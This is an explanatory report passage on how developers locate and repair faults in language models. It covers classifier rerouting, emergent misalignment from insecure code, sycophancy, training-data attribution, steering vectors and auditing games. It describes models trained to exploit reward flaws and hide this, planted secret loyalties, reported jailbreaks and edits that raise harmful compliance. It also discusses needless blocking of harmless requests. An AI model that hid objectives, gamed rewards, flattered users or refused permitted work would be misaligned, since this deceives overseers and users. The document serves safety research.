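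### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's 2026 models use classifiers to choose which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. The safeguards were separable by domain, since Anthropic could switch off those for biology and leave those for cybersecurity running.

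Selling one model with and without its safeguards is in effect a public ablation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a software developer who blogs as paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands, and that the cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the weights are identical, the model's training cannot explain the difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Anthropic still offered the model in both forms when it released version 5.2 in November.

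Rerouting can also make a fault in a classifier look like a fault in the model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company showed within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

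That diagnosis depends on knowing which model answered. Anthropic said at launch that it would tell users about every switch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. For the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users will get a notice and a label on each rerouted answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed may trigger a switch. A user could look for the trigger by removing one file at a time and asking again.

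Some of these needless switches are not faults by Anthropic's standards. The company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a "safety margin". If a biology student's homework question falls inside the margin, the classifier is working as intended when it blocks the question. The student's complaint is about where Anthropic drew the line, so an engineer would find no broken part to fix.

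Outsiders also find it hard to check who is right when an attack seems to succeed. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A harmful-looking answer could mean that the classifier missed the request, that it correctly judged the request harmless, or that it flagged the request and the weaker model answered badly. Knowing the classifier's verdict and which model answered would help considerably to settle such a dispute.

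The weaker fallback model is also a component that can fail. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A stricter classifier would not prevent such failures, because it would send more requests to the model that had failed. The fallback still limits the damage, since an attacker who gets past its defences reaches a less capable model.

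## Experiments on fine-tuned behaviour

A trained refusal can't be switched off separately, as a classifier can, because the same weights also produce everything else the model writes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured how one training example, in which a request for a story about murdering a warthog was refused, affected the model's features. These are patterns in its activations that researchers can link to a topic or style. The example pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope. But it also shifted others, including one for figurative language about aggression, and the model may have learned to be less informative in general.

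An engineer will not find the example by searching the weights either. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that the effect of a single example spreads so thinly over the weights that it is hard to distinguish from noise.

Suppose the charity retrains its model, and the new version won't tell the father how to cook for his daughter. The cause might be a batch of training examples in which the assistant declines to discuss food, or it might be the reward signal, the scores or preferences that steer training towards some replies and away from others. The charity might learn only that the refusals began after a particular stage of training, or it might find that an internal feature, perhaps one for eating disorders, has become active on ordinary cooking questions. All four findings could be true of the same failure, but they suggest different repairs.

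### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. These controls rule out fine-tuning in general as the cause. But someone who saw the malicious answers first would have had little reason to suspect the coding examples.

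Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to find by reading the training examples.

In another experiment, the fault was in the reward signal. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and was trained on a grader's scores. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned in several of the fields tested, even though it had no bad answers to copy. An engineer who checked only the training questions would have found nothing wrong. But the grader is a component in the strict sense, so a fault there should be fairly easy to trace if somebody thinks to look.

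To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They gave the same 44 prompts to the model before and after the bad training and computed, for each feature *i*,

> Δ*ᵢ* = average activation after − average activation before

Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 features that had risen strongly, out of 2.1 million. They artificially raised each one in the original model to see whether this produced misaligned answers, and lowered it in the misaligned models to see whether this suppressed such answers. These tests left ten features. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every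 aligned one.

This suggests a mechanism involving the many characters in a model's pre-training text. If developers then train the model on bad advice, it can easily fit the examples by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice, and it picks up that character's other habits too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant part of the activation space before any misaligned version of the model existed.

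The toxic persona feature can also reveal a dormant fault. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and at 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues concede that their case was easy because they had planted the fault, knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short training run. They also found a fault that nobody had planted, in an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. They think its training had probably generalized badly, but they did not trace the behaviour to particular examples.

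Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, again with planted bad advice. They found similar persona features, but how much a feature's activation rose did not predict how much misalignment it could cause. Only about a fifth of the features they picked by hand as likely causes produced misaligned answers when their activation was increased. Comparing activations gives an engineer a list of candidate features, each of which still needs testing.

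They then tried to trace the features back to pre-training. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features, and found text about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably bring the misalignment back. It returned at rates of up to 10.4 per cent when another model first turned the documents into questions and answers. Random documents converted in the same way produced a rate of 4.0 per cent in the same model, so both content and form matter. Nobody knows whether these particular documents were in the models' training data.

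### Which stage of training?

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, suggests that it is hard to identify which training stage caused a fault, even though developers usually save a copy of the model after each stage. Nobody introduced this fault deliberately. Much of the work uses OLMo 3, a family of models whose training data and intermediate copies are public. After pre-training, its developers train it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of replies with one marked as better (preference training), and finally on tasks with checkable answers.

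In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked each copy of the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object to its answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 per cent of the time after preference training. The last training stage changed this rate little.

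Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on three families of models. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In their own test of whether OLMo 3 gives in to objections, the rate rose from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent.

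The two teams disagree more about the size of the effect than its direction. When users objected to a correct answer, both found that preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3, another open model, somewhat less so. But Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, with objections that grew more elaborate, up to citing sources. Such pressure may make a model give in at every training stage, and so hide a jump that milder objections reveal. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such conflicts are partly an artefact of counting changed answers. That count combines how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer initially, and the later stages of training mostly change the firmness. Which stage is at fault therefore depends on which failure the engineer is trying to trace.

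### Scoring the training examples

Training-data attribution tries to find the examples responsible. The standard method estimates what would happen to a behaviour if one example *z* counted slightly more in training:

> influence(*z*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*)

Here *φ* measures the behaviour, such as the rate of harmful answers, and *ℓ*(*z*) measures how badly the model predicts the example. ∇ stands for the effect of a tiny change in each weight. From right to left, ∇*ℓ*(*z*) describes how the example pushes on the weights, *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists that push, and ∇*φ* converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that more of this example would increase the behaviour.

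*H* has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Even with an approximation, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples in *Concept Influence*, not counting the work of approximating *H*. A much simpler method, which checks how far each example's activations point in a direction linked to the behaviour, took 57 seconds. At those rates, scoring the 378,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 2 would take about five days with the first method and six hours with the second.

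A score is only an estimate, so it needs to be tested by removing the high-scoring examples and retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on OLMo 3, which gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55. The scores clearly contain information, but the misalignment came from the faulty data as a whole, and training on only the low-scoring examples could still make a model misaligned.

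The influential examples also differed between models. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same data twice with different random seeds, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A developer therefore can't compile a list of bad examples for one model and reuse it for the next.

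Different attribution methods may also trace the same behaviour to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that somebody could choose the method whose answer suits them. An outsider checking a company's account of a fault would need to know which methods the company tried, as well as the one it reported.

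### When nobody planted the fault

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested attribution on both kinds of fault. For the planted fault, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to pick 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

| How they chose what to remove | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
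|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence formula, approximated | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

A language model that simply read the examples did best, and the method that needed the most computation barely beat chance. The next experiments covered seven habits that OLMo 3 picks up in ordinary fine-tuning, such as using bold, presenting both sides of an argument and telling people that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the examples was generally no better than removing a random tenth. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 per cent left the habit intact. The model still used bold even after every bold marker was deleted from the training data.

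One probe, for references to ethical theories, seemed to work. But the retrained model had also lost most of the other habits, because it had become a poor assistant overall. An engineer who measured only references to ethical theories would have concluded that the probe worked.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired an assistant's character at an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. When they trained only on coding problems, most of the habits still appeared. This resembles the toxic persona, where habits that were absent from the training examples also came from a character.

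Refusal was the exception. It did not increase with training on coding problems alone, it fell when Rosser and Lee removed the examples their methods had picked, and it came back when they added such examples to the coding data. This is encouraging because safety depends on refusal more than on any other fine-tuned behaviour. But Rosser and Lee used a small sample of the real training data and adjusted only a limited set of added weights, so the result needs repeating at full scale.

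Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also traced a naturally arising fault in refusal to the training data. After preference training, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant reply and the old refusal over 150 prompts, then ranked the preference pairs by how closely their own activation differences matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training cut harmful replies by 63 per cent. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model as judge.

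Blank and colleagues tried the same technique on sycophancy in OLMo 3, and it had little effect even after they removed 60,000 pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports that removing 30,000 reduced sycophancy only slightly. The data may not have contained any examples that caused the behaviour. Only 4 per cent of it was multi-turn conversations, and users corrected a fact in just 11 cases, none of which showed the model giving in.

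The cause turned out to be the pairing. In about half of the data, a large model called Qwen3-32B had written every preferred reply, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected reply. The large model's rate of sycophancy was 22.5 times the small one's. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo 3 give in 35 per cent of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels and kept the prompts and replies the same, the figure was 0.6 per cent. They then trained 15 models with other pairs of writers, using *s* for a writer's rate of sycophancy, and found that

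> ln(*s*(preferred writer) / *s*(rejected writer))

accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became.

This is an interaction failure inside a dataset, since each pair looks sound and only the pattern across all of them is faulty. No single example is responsible, but the failure can be localized to the choice of writers, which developers can change. Finer localization is useful only down to the level at which the fault exists.

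### Searching for hidden behaviour

In all these cases somebody already knew what was wrong. Auditing games test whether people can find a fault without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit imaginary flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send it messages. This fits the idea that access matters, but because only one team failed, we can't tell whether the weights or the data made the difference. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version of the model on which standard techniques never succeeded, partly because the flaws were fictional and an outsider would not recognize their effects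 in a reply.

Human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent had ten guesses at the behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent without examining the target's internals.

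Tools that read or alter the activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The agent sometimes made poor use of the evidence these tools found. For a model that secretly wrote code to pass particular tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

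The way the experimenters planted the behaviour mattered more than most of the tools. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent when they trained a model on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 per cent when they used demonstrations and the stronger training. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors succeeded in finding planted biases mainly when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's models before using them and found that only seven showed the planted behaviour reliably. Its method worked on all seven, but an auditor who had failed on the other six might have had little to find.

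Success rates like these don't carry over directly to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that arose from ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit would transfer. The games are also limited as evidence about localizability because they test only detection. An agent wins by naming the behaviour and doesn't have to identify which examples or rewards produced it.

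### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer who has just retrained a model can compare it with the previous version, which outside auditors often lack. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control in software, where programmers review what changed instead of rereading the whole program. One approach learns a shared list of features from both versions and looks for those that changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, including false facts and emergent misalignment, and reliably isolated directions that caused the behaviours.

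Comparing outputs may work about as well. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that became more likely after fine-tuning, even in text unrelated to the planted behaviour, and found hidden objectives in settings where an earlier method had failed. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how the replies of two versions differed, and it did about as well as a sparse autoencoder. The charity could afford to put a few thousand old questions to both versions and ask a third model what had changed.

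The internal comparisons can also mislead, because part of what looks like a change in the model can come from the tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which researchers knew exactly what two models shared. An apparent difference showed up when the feature list was short relative to the number of things it had to represent, and disappeared when the list was longer.

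Comparison has also found changes that no one planted. According to Ai2, the institute that makes the OLMo models, Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* found a cluster of fan-fiction requests in preference data in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training had made the model more willing to write these stories, a change that probably no one would have designed a test for in advance. *Predictive data debugging* also found that ordinary preference data made models better overall but less robust to certain harmful requests.

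### Repairing what training put in

Knowing where a fault came from allows targeted repairs for at least some faults. Goodfire compared three such repairs on OLMo 2, and each required repeating the preference training.

| Repair | Fall in harmful replies | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspicious pairs | 63% | None found in maths, following instructions or needless refusals |
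| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected replies | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
| Remove everything written by the 4 worst of the 20 models that produced the data | 84% | No loss in maths |

The coarsest repair worked best. Perhaps the four models had spread the fault over many pairs that did not look suspicious individually, much as in the sycophancy case.

Swapping every label reduced sycophancy to far below its level before preference training. But it would also teach the model to prefer the small model's replies in every other respect, so no developer would ship the result. A more practical fix is to choose different models to write the replies. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the half of the data in which many models had written the replies and GPT-4.1 had judged them, sycophancy rose by less than half as much.

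Developers can also select data before they train. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a collection of human-written conversations. Its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, but its score for harmful character also rose, from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that looked safest produced the same instruction-following score and a harm score of 0.8. Some of this reduction in harm may come from training on less data.

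A repair can work without any diagnosis. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, after which 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, left 0.5 per cent misaligned. A developer who had wrongly blamed the model's health data would have trained it on correct health advice, seen the malicious answers almost disappear, and taken that as proof that the diagnosis was right.

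Of the two repaired models, the one repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the training had suppressed the symptom but left more of the original fault in place. Some other kinds of misaligned behaviour had not returned to normal in either model after 180 steps. Testing for the original fault as well as the symptom would reveal the difference between the models, but only a developer who knew about the insecure code would think to run that test.

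The charity faces the reverse problem with the father's question. Suppose it finds and removes the examples that taught the model to avoid talking about food, then retrains. Those examples may also have taught the model to decline requests for 1,200-calorie diets. Before releasing the retrained version, the charity would have to test it again on the dangerous questions as well as the harmless ones, and compare its answers with the old version's.

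## Experiments on activation edits

An activation edit has the off switch that a trained refusal lacks, but its effects can spread to behaviours that nobody meant to touch.

### Building an edit

The most common edit, called steering, adds a direction *v* (the steering vector) at strength *α* to the activations *h* of one layer:

> *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

To find *v*, engineers compare examples. In a method called contrastive activation addition, they write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question with each answer, record the activations at the answer letter, and average the differences over all *N* questions:

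> *v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(question, answer with the behaviour) − *h*(question, answer without it)]

The subtraction cancels most of what the two versions share but keeps anything that regularly differs between them, including differences the engineer didn't intend. If the warm answers in a set of examples also tend to be the compliant ones, the "warmth" vector will contain some compliance.

Suppose the charity wants its chatbot to sound warmer, and suppose the layer has three activations instead of several thousand. Warm answers average (3, 1, 0) and cold ones (1, 1, 1), so *v* = (2, 0, −1). A user asks for a 1,200-calorie diet plan, which produces *h* = (1, 2, 2). With *α* = 1.5,

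> *h*′ = (1, 2, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (4, 2, 0.5)

The first number tracks warmth and has risen from 1 to 4, as the charity wanted. But the third number has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and if it drives refusal, the model may now write the diet plan.

### What a replay can settle

The charity can replay the request many times with *α* set to 1.5 and to zero. If the model usually writes the plan with the edit and declines without it, the edit caused the failure. This test is cleaner than most tests of a fine-tuned model because the weights and the prompt stay the same.

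The replay does not show why the edit had this effect. The vector might have weakened refusal directly, or made the model so sycophantic that it complied. The vector might also be sound but applied too strongly.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked well alone but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often ordinary ones do. Still, the charity can't assume that a tested edit is safe at twice the strength, or that two tested edits are safe together. If the pair caused a failure, switching off either edit might stop it, even though neither would be faulty on its own.

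### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They sent the models harmful requests from a standard benchmark, with and without two simple attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies.

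Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its rate of harmful compliance from 4 to 42 per cent. Adding an attack brought the rate to 80 per cent. This case was extreme; without an attack, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for this model over all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. Some edits made models safer. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs lowered the success of attacks, an effect that an engineer could not have guessed from the trait's name.

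Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the refusal direction, *r*, which they computed by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They measured its overlap with each steering vector as

> cos(*v*, *r*) = *v*·*r* / (|*v*| |*r*|)

which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). In the charity's example *r* is (0, 0, 1), so the overlap is −1/√5, or about −0.45. In five of the six models, the overlap accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation between traits in how steering affected one of the attacks. In the smallest model it accounted for 2 per cent.

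If the overlap does the damage, removing it should undo the damage. With *r* scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

> *v*⊥ = *v* − (*v*·*r*)*r* = (2, 0, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0)

The charity's edit would then produce (4, 2, 2), which is just as warm and does not change the refusal number. The correction helped much less in real models, where it shrank the average change in harmful compliance by 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models and by 11 per cent in the smallest.

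The overlap was good at predicting which edits would do harm, but removing it left most of the harm in place. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild what the correction removed. The overlap may also be partly a marker for something else the harmful vectors have in common. They had found a contributor to the failure, but correcting it was not enough to make the vector safe to ship.

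### A repair without a diagnosis

Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same group, tried again without assuming that they knew the harmful direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they used an optimizer to search for a direction to remove from each steering vector. Removing this direction had to restore refusals of harmful requests, preserve the intended change in behaviour and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance, averaged over three steered traits and seven scenarios, six of which used an attack.

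| Edit | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors produced 88 to 113 per cent of the intended effect, depending on the model. All the requirements mattered. In one test on Llama, dropping the limits on false refusals and on lost effect raised false refusals by 50 percentage points.

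The learned direction worked much better than the refusal direction as a repair, but it doesn't clearly explain the fault any better. Both Qwen models ended up safer than they had been with no edit. If the optimizer had only removed a harmful part of the vector, compliance in the 7-billion-parameter model should have returned to its unedited rate of about 24.5 per cent. It fell to 15.7 per cent, so the rest of the vector must have been making the model more likely to refuse. The charity might welcome that, but an edit meant to make its chatbot sound warmer would also contain a safeguard that the charity did not design.

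### Forecasting side effects

An edit can change other behaviours besides harmful compliance. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent. In each of three models (two Gemma and one Qwen), they found vectors that reliably steered about 50 of these behaviours. They generated about 128,000 replies per model at various steering strengths, and another model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours.

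Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. The charity's warmth edit might therefore make answers about food longer and more detailed, which its users do not always need.

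Side effects were often asymmetric. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness increased expressed uncertainty, but steering towards expressed uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. Overlap can't predict these cases because it is the same for *v* with *w* as for *w* with *v*. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

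Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal, which seems to contradict the audit. Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The audit measured success rates on harmful requests, whereas Ong and colleagues used many more behaviours and scored refusal across six sets of prompts, only one of which was borderline harmful. Perhaps overlap matters mainly when a request is harmful enough that the model might refuse it. Until somebody runs both tests on the same vectors, a large negative overlap is a good reason to worry about an edit, but a small overlap isn't evidence that the edit is safe.

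Their own forecast follows the edit through the model. They trained a probe *rⱼ* to recognize each behaviour *j* from activations a few layers after the edit. They also fitted a matrix *W* that predicts those later activations from the ones at the edited layer. The forecast effect of vector *vᵢ* on behaviour *j* is

> forecast*ᵢⱼ* = (*Wvᵢ*)·*rⱼ*

The method needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies, generated without steering. For the tenth of side effects it ranked strongest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was much weaker at ranking the full set of side effects. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of between 0.27 and 0.39 with the measured effects, while two halves of the measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 or better.

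The charity can use a forecast like this to decide what to test first, but it still has to choose good tests and run them. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a broader set of eleven measures that combines multiple-choice tests of knowledge and truthfulness with scores for the fluency and relevance of written replies.

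### A training fault inside a vector

Steering can also transfer a fault from one model to another. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, the data that had made GPT-4o broadly malicious. They ran each model on the same 6,000 coding prompts before and after this training, then added the average difference in activations to the original model's activations without changing its weights. The table shows how often each version gave coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

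| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The edit did more harm than the training it came from, perhaps partly because Cao and colleagues added three times the average difference. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the insecure examples probably caused the harm. However, the benchmark measures compliance with harmful requests. The original finding about insecure code was that models gave malicious answers to innocent questions, and a model can show one problem without the other.

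Stronger edits did not always produce more harmful answers. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count. Judged by the harm rate alone, the strongest edit would have looked safe.

A replay with the edit off would trace these harmful answers to the vector in minutes. Tracing them further, to the insecure code, requires a record of how the vector was made. The vector's numbers don't include that record, so a developer who downloads a ready-made vector may have no way to learn how it was made. The charity should therefore store each vector with the examples, model versions and layer used to make it.

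### Does finding the place help to change it?

So far the engineer has known where the edit is and wanted to know what it did. Researchers also try to find where a model produces a behaviour, then change the behaviour by editing the model there. It seems obvious that finding the location should help with the edit.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an early open model. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92 to 0.1 per cent. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brought the answer back, those layers appeared to store the fact. They then tried to replace each fact by editing the weights at different layers.

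A fact's apparent location in the model did not predict where editing worked best. At the layer engineers usually edited, the correlation between how strongly a fact appeared to be stored there and how well editing worked was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

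That experiment concerned weights and a model that is now very old, but later work on activations supports the same conclusion. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads, small units that move information between words. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. When they optimized the edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, although a simple edit had worked better at the chosen heads and so seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness resides there. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning the entire model. Fixing a behaviour with an edit at one place is therefore weak evidence that the fault was there.

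A behaviour can also resist editing when its location in the model is well established. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) examined mathematical solutions in which the model's only mistake was one wrong plus or minus sign. One such error led a Qwen model to answer 323 instead of 83. They replayed the written solutions in five models and found that 70 to 100 per cent of the errors formed in the last quarter of the layers, depending on the model and task. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most.

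The share of wrong minus signs that this edit flipped ranged from 4 to 93 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the fewest flips, about 4 per cent on both tasks, even though its errors were the most consistently located, at 97 and 100 per cent. It seems to write the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, so editing a few of them changes little. The last quarter of the layers is a coarse location, but Agarwal and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance, including that Phi-4 would resist the edit, and an edit of the same size in a random direction flipped only 1 of 923 signs.

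Where the edit worked, it often changed correct outputs too. On one task it flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represented "minus" and did not distinguish wrong minus signs from correct ones. The charity could run into the same problem if it subtracted a refusal direction to fix false refusals, because the model would probably also stop refusing requests for diet plans.

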